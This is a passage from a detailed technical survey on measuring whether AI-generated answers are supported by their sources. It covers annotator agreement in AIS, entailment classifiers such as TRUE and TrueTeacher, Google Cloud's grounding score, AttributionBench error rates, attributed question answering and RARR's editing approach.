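Pairs of annotators gave the same attribution verdict 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. These figures are hard to interpret alone because annotators can agree by chance. If two annotators each marked a random 90% of items as attributable, they would agree 82% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is defined as α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For attribution, alpha was 0.69 on CNN/DM, 0.74 on ToTTo, 0.76 on QReCC and 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Rashkin and colleagues call this agreement moderate to high, and suggest that it was lowest on the CNN/DM summaries because they are longer.

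The correction for chance agreement can lower the score sharply when nearly every item passes. *ragR* (2026), which describes software for testing systems that answer from retrieved documents, reports an experiment in which two annotators disagreed on only one of 30 statements. Their score on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was zero because one of them had passed every statement. Alpha and kappa are therefore best read alongside the raw agreement and the share of items that passed.

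Annotators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. To check for this, two of the AIS paper's authors rated 50 examples from QReCC and 50 from CNN/DM, first separately and then by discussing their answers until they agreed. They could accept either verdict when a case was ambiguous. Alpha between the annotators and these expert ratings was 0.54 on QReCC and 0.61 on CNN/DM, lower than among the annotators themselves. When the annotators disagreed with the experts, they were usually more lenient.

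One disagreement concerned the singer John Mayer. A user asks which charity he works for, and the system replies that he created the Back to You fund in 2002. In the source, the sentence about the fund gives only the surname "mayer". The annotators accepted the reply, but the experts rejected it because the passage might be about someone else. The passage also lists Jennifer Aniston and Katy Perry among Mayer's former partners, so anyone who follows celebrity news would be sure who he is, but only by relying on knowledge from outside the source.

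The experts' verdict is also open to question. The next sentence of the passage explains that the foundation auctions "john mayer items" such as guitar picks, so a reader who had never heard of him could still make the connection. The two experts knew the framework better than anyone, but their consensus on a case like this is still a considered opinion that could be wrong.

Raters treated similar gaps differently, passing the Mayer example and narrowly failing the Veneman one. When a source refers only to "the event" and the question is about the Hero golf challenge, the instructions recommend flagging it rather than passing or failing it. Rashkin and colleagues later found they had to set standards for names, such as whether a surname is enough to identify someone.

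Agreement with the experts was far worse on whether summaries were interpretable. The annotators matched the experts 60% of the time, and alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. The annotators accepted one summary in which the broadcaster Charlie Stayt left out the letter "c" when he wrote "the word" on a whiteboard. The experts found it unclear because it never gives the word. Only summaries rated interpretable are then rated for attribution, so stricter raters would have produced AIS scores for a different set of summaries.

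Leniency does less harm when the aim is to rank systems, provided it raises every score by a similar amount. It won't always, since a system that writes mostly about famous people would gain more from raters' background knowledge than one that writes about obscure officials.

### Judging longer answers

Most of the texts in the AIS study were short. More recent studies have tested human judgment on the long, cited answers that search assistants now produce. The largest, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), analysed almost 11,000 human judgments of answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics. The submissions came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

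NIST's assessors judged whether each sentence had full, partial or no support from the first passage it cited. Checking only the first citation saved money, but it meant that a sentence drawing on two passages could be rated as partially supported at best. The assessors judged 22 of the topics without seeing a model's label and the other 14 after seeing one from OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose instructions included the "according to" test from AIS.

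When assessors couldn't see GPT-4o's label, they chose the same one for 56% of the sentences. Much of the disagreement involved the middle category, partial support. AIS would count partial support as a failure, and if it is merged with no support, the published percentages imply agreement of about 74%. The assessors were stricter than the model, finding no support for 35% of sentences compared with the model's 18%. When they could see the model's label, agreement on the three levels rose to 72%. The label may have helped them notice things they would have missed, or it may have swayed them. The two conditions also used different topics, so the study can't separate these explanations.

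When an assessor and a model disagree, either could be wrong, so Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disputed sentences afresh. For sentences from the first group of topics, this person agreed with the original assessor 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time, and chose the remaining label in the other cases. These figures don't measure how often two people agree in general, because the sample contained only disputed sentences. They also depend on one extra judge. Still, they are a reason not to treat a single assessor's label as the truth.

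Some of the human mistakes were oversights. One passage gives the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19 and calls their romance age-appropriate, yet an assessor found no support for a sentence that repeated this. Assessors tended to miss statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Occasionally they made the opposite mistake and marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these assessors relied on what they remembered about the topic, which is the same weakness as in the Mayer example.

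Unclear writing also makes attribution harder to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language model checked the same claims from long research reports and agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. When they disagreed, the researcher was stricter 85% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% when the study excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret. This is good evidence for the AIS practice of removing unclear text before raters judge attribution, at least if they apply the first question strictly.

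Annotators often know which of their verdicts are doubtful. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a method of tracing unsupported claims, annotators labelled 560 claims, and alpha dropped to 0.38 on those where at least one annotator reported being unsure. *VeriTrail* suggests that future work might record the spread of opinion alongside a single label. Agreement can still be high on long material. In *MMLongCite* (2025), a test of models that answer questions about long collections of text and images, three people judged the answers' citations, and their alpha stayed above 0.83.

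Errors on individual sentences can partly cancel out when researchers average over many sentences. Thakur and colleagues ranked the TREC submissions once by the assessors' labels and once by GPT-4o's. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was above 0.79, although the labels had matched only 56% of the time in the from-scratch condition. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found a similar pattern for answers of up to 400 words, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B instead of GPT-4o. The human and model scores ranked the systems similarly but differed more on individual topics.

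In a small study, the choice of annotator can determine which system appears to win. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators judged the same 100 cited claims, 50 from each of two systems. One annotator found 78% of the claims supported for both systems. The other found 78% supported for one system and 86% for the other, a difference of four claims in 50 that could easily be chance.

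## Replacing raters with an entailment classifier

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to repeat every time a developer changes a system. Google researchers therefore looked for software that could reproduce the raters' judgments, and some of the best candidates were entailment classifiers, which estimate whether a statement follows from a passage. Researchers call a classifier's output AutoAIS when they use it in place of the human AIS rating.

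An entailment classifier replaces raters on only the second of the two AIS questions, whether the source supports the text. It therefore scores even text that a human rater would have rejected as unclear.

### From two texts to a verdict

The classifier receives the source as its "premise" and the generated text as its "hypothesis". It returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. The developer sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and counts every text that scores above it as supported. A higher threshold lets fewer unsupported texts through but also rejects more supported ones.

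The classifier Google released is a version of T5, which produces its answers as text. According to its Hugging Face model card, *t5 xxl true nli mixture*, it takes both texts in one line of input and outputs "1" for entailment or "0" for no entailment. The probability the model assigns to "1" can serve as the score.

*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of automatic checking methods, includes an example about the word "philately". The source explains that "philately", the study of stamps, is the English version of the French word "philatélie", which Georges Herpin coined in 1864. The sentence "The English word 'philately' comes from French" follows from this and should score close to 1. A dialogue system instead wrote that philately "is actually a french word coined by george herpin". Almost every word of that reply appears in the source, but it should score close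 to 0 because the source describes "philately" as English. The three best methods in the comparison all got it wrong.

Unlike GopherCite's raters, a classifier that works as intended passes a false statement if the source makes it too.

### How TRUE compared the methods

Before TRUE, researchers usually developed and tested each checking method on a single task. Honovich and colleagues built TRUE from 11 datasets in which people had already judged whether a text agreed with its source. Five datasets covered summarization, three dialogue, two fact-checking and one paraphrasing. They used different rating scales, so the researchers converted every rating to yes or no. For example, where experts had rated summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency, a summary counted as consistent only if every expert gave it a 5. Like AIS, TRUE does not measure whether a statement is true in the outside world.

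The researchers compared 12 methods by ROC AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen supported text than to a randomly chosen unsupported one. The values are multiplied by 100, so guessing gets 50 and perfect separation gets 100. The table shows averages over nine of the datasets. The researchers left out the two fact-checking sets because one method had been trained on examples from them.

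| Method | How it checks a text | Average ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Counts the words that the text shares with the source | 63.8 |
| BERTScore | Compares numerical representations of the words | 71.4 |
| BARTScore | Measures how probable a language model finds the text, given the source | 72.2 |
| Q² | Writes questions about the text, answers them from the source and compares the answers | 80.7 |
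| SummaC | Tests each sentence for entailment against each sentence of the source | 81.4 |
| T5 entailment model | Tests the whole text for entailment against the whole source | 81.5 |
| Average of the last three | Combines their scores | 86.0 |

Counting shared words works badly because a text can keep every word and change the meaning. In the first sentence of one pair, Tommy Lee produces some music tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays drums on them. In the second, the two men swap roles. On the dataset that contains this pair, word overlap scored 51.1, barely better than guessing, while the T5 model scored 86.4.

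The T5 model in the table has 11 billion parameters. Honovich and colleagues trained it on Adversarial NLI, a collection of entailment examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. A smaller T5 with the same training averaged 76.8. Google trained the classifier it released on six other datasets, so the 81.5 is not its score. Three of the six (FEVER, PAWS and VitaminC) also supply test examples for TRUE, so the released model's scores on those would probably be inflated.

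Some of the apparent mistakes were errors by the annotators. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples that the three best methods had all misjudged and found that the human label was wrong in 35. In a random sample of 100 examples, ten labels were wrong, so even a perfect classifier would have scored below 100.

All three methods did worse on sources longer than about 200 words. Length may not be the whole explanation. Nearly all the long sources in TRUE are news articles paired with summaries, while the short ones come from other tasks, and summaries could be harder to check.

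### Why raw accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. It depends heavily on how many of the texts are supported. If *p* is that share, then

accuracy = *p*(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*)(1 − false positive rate).

When *p* is close to 1, the second term is tiny, and a checker can score well without catching any unsupported text.

When most texts in a dataset have the same label, a program that gives every text that label can be more accurate than an entailment model. In SummEval, one of the datasets in TRUE, 81.6% of the summaries were consistent with their articles, so a program that passed every summary would be 81.6% accurate. The T5 entailment model was only 72.9% accurate, at a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error, but its ROC AUC was 80.5, compared with 50 for the program that passes everything. In another dataset, only 10.2% of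 the summaries were consistent, so a program that rejected every summary would be 89.8% accurate, compared with 66.7% for the T5 model.

Honovich and colleagues recommend ROC AUC because it doesn't depend on this share or on a threshold. But anyone who filters text with a classifier has to choose a threshold, and needs to know the false positive and false negative rates at that threshold.

### Training on a language model's labels

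Entailment datasets usually pair one sentence with another, so they give a classifier little practice at comparing a summary with a whole article. Earlier researchers had tried to make better training data by altering human-written summaries and labelling the results as inconsistent, but the alterations didn't always introduce an error. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) give the example of a news story about a Los Angeles fire truck that sank into a sinkhole. One method changed the summary to say that "water" nearly swallowed the truck, which is still consistent with the article because it describes the sinkhole as water-logged.

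TrueTeacher uses mistakes that summarizers actually make. Gekhman and colleagues trained T5 models of five sizes to write summaries and ran them all on the same news articles. They then used FLAN-PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, to label whether each summary agreed with its article, which produced about 1.4 million labelled examples. FLAN-PaLM marked 68% of the smallest model's summaries as inconsistent but only 14% of the largest model's, so the examples include both crude and subtle errors. In one summary of the fire truck story, the truck sinks and causes extensive flooding, but in the article the crew had gone there because of a report of flooding.

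Gekhman and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on these examples together with Adversarial NLI. Its average ROC AUC on TRUE's five summary datasets rose from 82.7 to 87.8. FLAN-PaLM, which had labelled the examples and is about fifty times larger, scored 84.9. The researchers suggest that the smaller model made up for its size by specialising in one task and training on texts similar to the test texts.

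Researchers also checked 100 of the labels against the AIS definition, 50 of each kind. Overall, 89% were right, but ten of the 50 "consistent" labels were wrong, compared with one of the 50 "inconsistent" labels. About two-thirds of the full collection is labeled "consistent", so its overall accuracy is probably closer to 86%. In the ten wrong "consistent" labels, FLAN-PaLM had accepted unsupported summaries, and a classifier trained on such labels could learn to do the same.

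Realistic summaries and good labels helped about equally. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 examples, a T5 trained on altered human summaries averaged 80.8. New labels from FLAN-PaLM raised the average to 85.3. Training on model-written summaries instead, with labels deliberately made as unreliable as the original ones, gave 85.5. Both changes together gave 86.4.

TrueTeacher was also the only method in that experiment that improved results on articles from a different news source, XSum. However, Gekhman and colleagues had trained their summarizers to write in XSum's style, so the classifier had already trained on similar summaries of other articles.

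### Dividing the source and the answer

A developer has to decide how much text to give the classifier at once, and each way of dividing it solves one problem but can create another.

Splitting a long source into passages keeps each premise short, like the ones in most entailment datasets. SummaC splits the source into single sentences. It scores each summary sentence against every sentence of the article, keeps the highest score, and averages these scores over the summary. But each extra passage gives the classifier another chance to accept an unsupported claim. If a classifier wrongly accepted an unsupported claim against 1% of passages, and the mistakes were independent, a claim compared with 50 passages would have about a 40% chance of being accepted (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

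A claim that depends on two passages has the opposite problem. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial checking service, includes two passages about *Titanic*. The first states that the film is about the sinking of the RMS Titanic and stars Kate Winslet. The second describes the ship as the largest moving object ever built at the time but doesn't mention Winslet. The claim that Winslet starred in a film about what was then the largest moving object ever built depends on both passages. The table shows the correct verdicts when a checker has one passage or both.

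| Text to check | First passage alone | Second passage alone | Both passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winslet starred in a film about a ship that was then the largest moving object ever built | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Winslet starred in a film about the RMS Titanic | Supported | Unsupported | Supported |
| The RMS Titanic was then the largest moving object ever built | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |

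A classifier that compares the full claim with one passage at a time should give it a low score both times, so keeping the higher score doesn't help. The developer can join the passages, which makes the premise long again, or split the claim into the two smaller claims in the lower rows, each of which needs only one passage to support it.

Splitting an answer into small claims also shows which part is wrong, but the pieces must stay connected. Suppose a program splits the same claim into "Winslet starred in a film about a ship" and "A ship was then the largest moving object ever built". If the second passage were about a different ship, both pieces would still pass even though the original claim would be unsupported. Chiang and Lee exploited the same weakness with paragraphs that merged people with the same name.

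The third choice is whether to rewrite sentences so that they stand alone. A classifier given only "It was released in 1997" can't resolve what "it" refers to. Replacing "it" with "the film *Titanic*" solves this, but a program that substituted the ship instead would turn a supported sentence into nonsense. Rewriting can also add claims that the original sentence didn't make, as in the baking competition example.

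Short answers to questions are easier to handle because a fixed template can supply the missing context. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023) gave their classifiers a hypothesis of the form "the answer to the question … is …", which turns a fragment such as "Castleford" into a full claim.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *AttributionBench* that adding the question to the input did not improve the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. With the question included, the model sometimes rejected a supported claim because the evidence didn't answer the question. AIS annotators had to learn to avoid the same mistake.

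### What Google Cloud's support score means

Google Cloud sells a grounding check that takes less than half a second, so developers can run it on each chatbot reply. The developer sends an answer and up to 200 passages, which Google calls "facts". The service returns a support score from 0 to 1 for the answer, with citations for each supported sentence.

According to Google Cloud's documentation, the score "loosely approximates the fraction of claims" supported by one or more of the passages. The service treats each sentence as one claim and requires the passages to entail all of it. A sentence that names Google's founders correctly but says the company was founded in 1975 therefore counts as unsupported. The service skips remarks such as "Here is what I found", which need no support.

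One example answer has two sentences. The first correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic*, and the second gives Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. Winslet was in the film but Pitt wasn't, so the second sentence gets no citation, and the answer scores 0.54. This score means that about half of the answer's sentences passed, not that the answer has a 54% chance of being right.

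High scores can be ambiguous too. Another two-sentence answer scores 0.95 although the service found support for both sentences. A 20-sentence answer with one invented sentence could get about the same score, since the other 19 have support. Under the AIS rule for whole outputs, only the first answer would pass. Developers can tell such cases apart more easily by switching on separate scores for each sentence.

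A second setting, the citation threshold, controls how strong a match must be before the service cites a passage. The default is 0.6, and a higher value gives fewer but stronger citations. Google also advises developers to break long documents into smaller passages and label them with details such as author or title. If a passage is labeled with Wikipedia as its author, the service can accept "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" but should give a lower score to a sentence that credits the claim to the provincial government.

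The citations need checking as well. In one of the documentation's examples, the service cites the second *Titanic* passage for the film's release in 1997, but only the first passage contains that date. This may be a mistake in the documentation rather than real output. The documentation also describes the support score as an indication of a response's "overall accuracy". That overstates what the score measures, because the service compares the answer only with the passages that the developer supplies, and a false answer can score close to 1 if those passages are wrong.

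### Item-by-item tests against human labels

Muller and colleagues collected human ratings for about 10,000 combinations of a question, a short answer and a Wikipedia passage. The questions were in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. A question-answering system found the passages, some of them in English, and wrote the answers. Three raters judged each combination, and the majority decided.

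Google's T5 classifier, working from English translations, matched the majority on 91% to 95% of items, depending on the language. PaLM 2, a later Google language model, reached 92% to 96% after training on only 250 of the rated examples. Part of this success came from the data. Most of the combinations were unsupported, and the answer often didn't appear in the passage at all, so a program that only searched the passage for the answer's exact words was already 84% to 92% accurate. The T5 classifier's advantage was clearer in ROC AUC, where it scored between 95 and 96 and the simple program between 72 and 88.

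The crude program fails on answers such as "Burmese", which the system gave as the mother tongue of the Marma people. The answer matched the reference, and the passage was about the Burmese language, but it never mentioned the Marma. Depending on the language, between 7% and 47% of answers that exactly matched the reference were likewise not supported by any passage the system had used.

Raters' background knowledge can also affect the human ratings in the comparison. The system was asked how many "countries" there are in the United States and answered "50". English-speaking raters accepted a passage about the 50 states as support, but Telugu-speaking raters did not. Muller and colleagues suspect that the English-speaking raters read the question more loosely because they were familiar with the United States.

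Li and colleagues used a harder benchmark, AttributionBench, which combines seven datasets, each with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The table gives the false positive and false negative rates for Google's T5 classifier and for GPT-4, which was told to reason before answering. Neither was trained on AttributionBench. The paper reports each type of error as a share of all claims, while the table uses only the unsupported claims for false positives and the supported claims for false negatives, so its rates are double the paper's.

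| Dataset | T5: unsupported claims passed | T5: supported claims rejected | GPT-4: unsupported claims passed | GPT-4: supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA (specialists' questions) | 36% | 55% | 53% | 28% |
| Stanford-GenSearch (AI search engines) | 32% | 31% | 39% | 17% |
| AttributedQA (short factual answers) | 16% | 14% | 20% | 16% |
| LFQA (long explanations) | 2% | 36% | 30% | 10% |
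| BEGIN (dialogue) | 10% | 17% | 37% | 7% |
| AttrEval-GenSearch (AI search engine) | 5% | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| HAGRID (information-seeking questions) | 29% | 14% | 37% | 10% |
| Average | 18% | 30% | 33% | 15% |

Averaged over the seven datasets, both models were 76% accurate, but the T5 classifier was too strict and GPT-4 was too lenient. If 90% of the claims had been supported and these average error rates had stayed the same, GPT-4 would have been 83% accurate and the T5 classifier 72%, even though GPT-4 would have accepted nearly twice as many unsupported claims. A program that accepted every claim would have been 90% accurate.

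Li and colleagues tried telling GPT-3.5 to be stricter, but this mainly replaced one kind of error with the other. Training helped more. A version of T5 with only 770 million parameters, trained on about 13,000 AttributionBench examples, slightly outscored GPT-4 without such training on new items from the same four datasets. On the specialists' questions, though, no model scored much above 60%, with or without training.

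Earlier results for prompted models had looked better. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging attribution in answers from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. New Bing also ran on GPT-4, and according to the paper, using a model to evaluate text from the same kind of model could bias the result.

Small trained models still compared well with larger prompted ones in 2025. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick out the sentences that support a given answer. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write questions and answers from chosen Wikipedia sentences, then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on the results. The small model outperformed the large one on three of four datasets. The widest gap was on HotpotQA,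 where an answer can depend on sentences from two articles. The small model found 69% of the necessary sentences there, and the large one found 38%. About nine in ten of the sentences either model chose were correct, so the large model mostly failed by leaving out part of the evidence, as in the Winslet example. Every answer in this test had support, so the test doesn't show how well either model would reject an unsupported one.

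GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are now several generations old, so a current model might score much higher on the same items. But longer and messier text is still difficult, as the disagreements in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* showed. Results above 90% on short Wikipedia answers are therefore weak evidence of how well a checker will handle long research reports.

### Where the checks go wrong

Li and colleagues sorted 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes by cause. They attributed 66% to faulty inferences or to details the model missed or misread. Another 27% arose because the annotators had seen information that the model had not, such as the rest of a web page, or because the label was doubtful. The remaining 7% included trouble with numbers, missing common sense and misunderstanding of the task.

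Many false positives come from plausible additions, which are hard to catch because they fit the rest of the story. In one example, the evidence describes someone who seems to have been a party leader and "fell out of favor with the regime", while the claim is that he became a traitor. GPT-3.5 treated the two as equivalent, but people can lose a government's favour without betraying anyone.

Automatic methods can miss a wrong number or a small change of wording when the other details are correct. One summary in TRUE gives the American activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 87 instead of 92 but is otherwise correct. In another, police question a French politician and his wife over claims that she "worked illegally", but the article refers to claims that she was paid for fake work. Q² scored this summary highly because most of the questions it generated had the same answer in both texts.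 Methods that average over many questions or sentences are especially likely to miss such errors. Using the lowest score instead of the average would catch more of them, but it would also reject more supported texts.

Missing qualifiers are hard for people to notice too, as GopherCite's toilet-bowl example showed. If raters overlook them, the resulting labels can't train a classifier to detect them.

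Inferences with several steps tend to produce false negatives. One AttributionBench claim is that Ireland last qualified for the football World Cup in 2002. According to the evidence, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". GPT-3.5 classified the claim as unsupported. Li and colleagues also judged that the extracted evidence couldn't support it, so they counted the human label as doubtful. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so a reader who knows which finals the passage means can reach the claim, and the annotators' label looks right.

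Other disputes depend on how much a checker may assume. In one case, the evidence was a statement that "Pickler and her partner" won, from a page about season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*, and the claim was that the winner was Kellie Pickler. Annotators rejected the claim because the surname was ambiguous, while GPT-3.5 accepted it. The AIS annotators had accepted a very similar inference about John Mayer, so a classifier trained on one group's labels would be wrong on such cases by the other group's standard.

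The definitions in TRUE and AIS differ on personal remarks. A dialogue system wrote that it had never heard of stamps but knew that philately was the study of them. The entailment methods rejected the reply, which Honovich and colleagues count as a mistake because TRUE excludes personal statements from the check. AIS makes no such exception, so its raters would probably have rejected the reply too.

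## Scoring systems that choose their own sources

The classifiers described so far compare a text with a source they are given. A search assistant must also find the source, so it can fail at either finding or writing. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an overview that was asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina. It drew on the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. An assistant can also give a correct answer with a source that doesn't support it, such as answering "Burmese" to a question about the Marma people and citing a passage that never mentions them. GopherCite chose its own quotation, so it could fail in both ways too.

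### Attributed question answering

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) presents a test built around this double requirement. The system receives a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to one paragraph in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. When asked for the order of Netflix's Marvel shows, for example, a system might list six titles and point to a paragraph that gives the years of each series.

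Five raters judged each answer using the two AIS questions. An answer passed if most of them found it both interpretable and fully supported by the paragraph. The score is the share of all questions whose answers passed, so an unclear answer counts as a failure instead of being excluded. Raters judged each system's answers to 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points.

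Bohnet and colleagues thought GopherCite's evaluation was too limited. It covered only one kind of system, and its 80% score is hard to interpret because Menick and colleagues said little about why raters had skipped the questions left out of the results. Bohnet's team at Google therefore compared three designs on the same questions.

In a "retrieve-then-read" system, a search program uses the question to find paragraphs, and a language model writes an answer from them. The best version used a neural search model called GTR to find 50 paragraphs and another model to reorder them. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters then wrote the answer from the top paragraph alone, and the system cited that paragraph.

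In "post-hoc retrieval", the model answers from memory and the system looks for a source afterwards. Here PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, answered after seeing 64 example questions with answers. GTR then searched with the combined question and answer, and the system cited the highest-ranked paragraph that contained the answer.

The researchers also fine-tuned PaLM to write an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page together, without searching. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, then picked a paragraph from that page. The table shows the best system of each design. "Exact match" is the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word.

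| Design | Exact match | AutoAIS | Human AIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then read | 41.1% | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Answer, then find a source | 49.5% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Generate answer and page address together | 50.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |

The retrieve-then-read system scored about ten points higher than the next best, although its T5 model was far smaller than PaLM. It needed the full Natural Questions training set. A post-hoc system that used fewer resources, with 64 fixed examples and BM25 search, still reached 48.6%.

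In one comparison, T5 read all 50 paragraphs before answering. The system scored 51.0% on human AIS when it cited the top-ranked paragraph and 63.3% when it cited the highest-ranked paragraph that contained the answer. The answers were identical, so the 12-point gain came entirely from better citations.

### Support and matching the reference answer

Exact match was the usual way to score question-answering systems, but it ignores the source. Across the systems in the study, its Pearson correlation with human AIS scores was only 0.45, on a scale where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. The system with the best exact-match score in the table has the worst AIS score.

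Some of the mismatches came from the reference answers. For the question of who voices Marge Simpson, the reference was "Julie Deborah Kavner", so "Julie Kavner" failed. The reference for Clemson University's last national football championship was 2016, but the system answered 2018 and cited a paragraph that included the later win. For the question of where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, the system answered "China", which its paragraph supported, but the references were "England" and the East India Company.

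AIS gives credit for all three answers without needing reference answers, but it can also give credit for a false one. Muller and colleagues found answers that were supported by their sources but differed in meaning from the reference answer, including one that named the liver as the largest organ. GopherCite's raters would have had to fail that answer if they knew that the skin is larger.

### Whole systems and single answers

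Scores from AutoAIS, the T5 entailment classifier, had a correlation of 0.96 with human AIS scores across systems. But when Bohnet and colleagues compared verdicts on each system's individual answers, the correlation was much lower and varied more. They recommend using AutoAIS to compare systems during development but advise against reading much into a single verdict.

Both findings can be true because the classifier's mistakes can cancel out. Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions, with the results below.

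| System | Supported, according to people | Supported answers the classifier rejects | Unsupported answers it passes | Supported, according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 12 | 32 |
| B | 50 | 12 | 11 | 49 |
| C | 70 | 12 | 10 | 68 |

The classifier's totals are within two points of the human totals, and the correlation across the three systems is above 0.99. But the classifier is wrong on 22 or 23 answers from each system, and within each system its verdicts on single answers correlate with the human verdicts at only about 0.5. These totals are reliable enough for choosing among the systems, but the classifier's verdict on a single answer from system B would be wrong almost a quarter of the time.

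AutoAIS's mistakes don't always cancel out. In the study, AutoAIS was within a point of human AIS for every retrieve-then-read system that used GTR, but two to seven points too low for every one that used BM25. This can exaggerate the benefit of a better search model. With the same 64 examples for PaLM, replacing BM25 with GTR raised AutoAIS by 8.2 points (from 41.9% to 50.1%) but human AIS by only 3.3 points (from 48.6% to 51.9%). Some of the discrepancy may be sampling error. The high correlation between AutoAIS and human AIS was also calculated across systems whose human AIS ranged from 26.0% to 65.5%, and a high correlation is easier to get when systems differ widely. It is weaker evidence that AutoAIS can separate two systems a few points apart.

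### Editing the text to fit its sources

A post-hoc system searches for support for what a model has already written. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), short for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision", also edits the text to agree with what the search finds. It works on text from any model.

PaLM first writes questions that cover the details of the text. An example in its instructions starts with a passage about how a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes, and one of the questions is how often this happens. RARR sends each question to Google Search, retrieves five web pages, and keeps the most relevant excerpt of up to four sentences. PaLM then compares the answers implied by the text and the excerpt. In the example, the excerpt gives an average of about two hours, so PaLM changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest unchanged. RARR repeats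 these steps for every question and returns the edited text with up to five excerpts as its evidence.

The researchers scored attribution by having raters apply AIS to each sentence and taking the average. They also measured preservation, which is how much of the original text survives:

preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance / original length, 0).

Intent is 1 if a rater judges that the revision completely keeps the original's purpose, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the revision. The combined score is the harmonic mean of attribution (*A*) and preservation (*P*), 2*AP*/(*A* + *P*), which is low if either score is low.

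Preservation is necessary because a system can raise its attribution score by deleting text. If four of an answer's ten sentences are supported, its attribution score is 40%. Deleting the other six raises the score to 100% without finding any new evidence. Replacing the answer with a retrieved document would also give a score of 100%, since a document supports itself.

An earlier editing system, EFEC, often did something like this. In one example, a model wrote that Justice Ashok Kumar Mathur headed India's 7th central pay commission, which was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC cut this to a single sentence about the commission's creation in 2014, which scored 100% for attribution and 0% for preservation. RARR changed the report's date to 2015 and scored 100% on both.

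The next table gives the results for PaLM's long answers to Natural Questions. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that can revise its replies after a search, has a different starting score because it gathered its own evidence.

| Editor | AIS before editing | AIS after editing | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% | 24.9% |
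| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0% |

EFEC would have ranked first on attribution alone. The RARR paper acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because neither EFEC nor LaMDA was designed to preserve a long text. The combined score also penalizes every deletion, even when the deleted claim was invented. RARR tends to keep claims it can't find support for, which raises its preservation score.

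An edit can also improve attribution while making the argument invalid. One passage contained the argument that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a source that gives him four fingers and corrected the number, but left the conclusion unchanged.

The wording of a search can affect which evidence a system finds. Gao, Dai and colleagues tried searching with the generated sentences instead of questions about them. A sentence claiming that California produces the most peaches led to an article that supported it. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article, according to which South Carolina had overtaken California. Searching with the claim would have preserved more of the original text and given it a supporting source, but left an outdated fact in place.

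Other results in the study make AutoAIS look less reliable than the 0.96 correlation does. Before any editing, AutoAIS scored the attribution of PaLM's long answers at 45.6%, ten points above the human score. On conversational replies, it scored LaMDA's revisions well above RARR's (36.2% to 29.4%), whereas people scored RARR's slightly higher (28.3% to 27.1%).

### Citation recall and precision

Long answers usually carry several citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures of how well those citations support the answer. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their combined citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentence.

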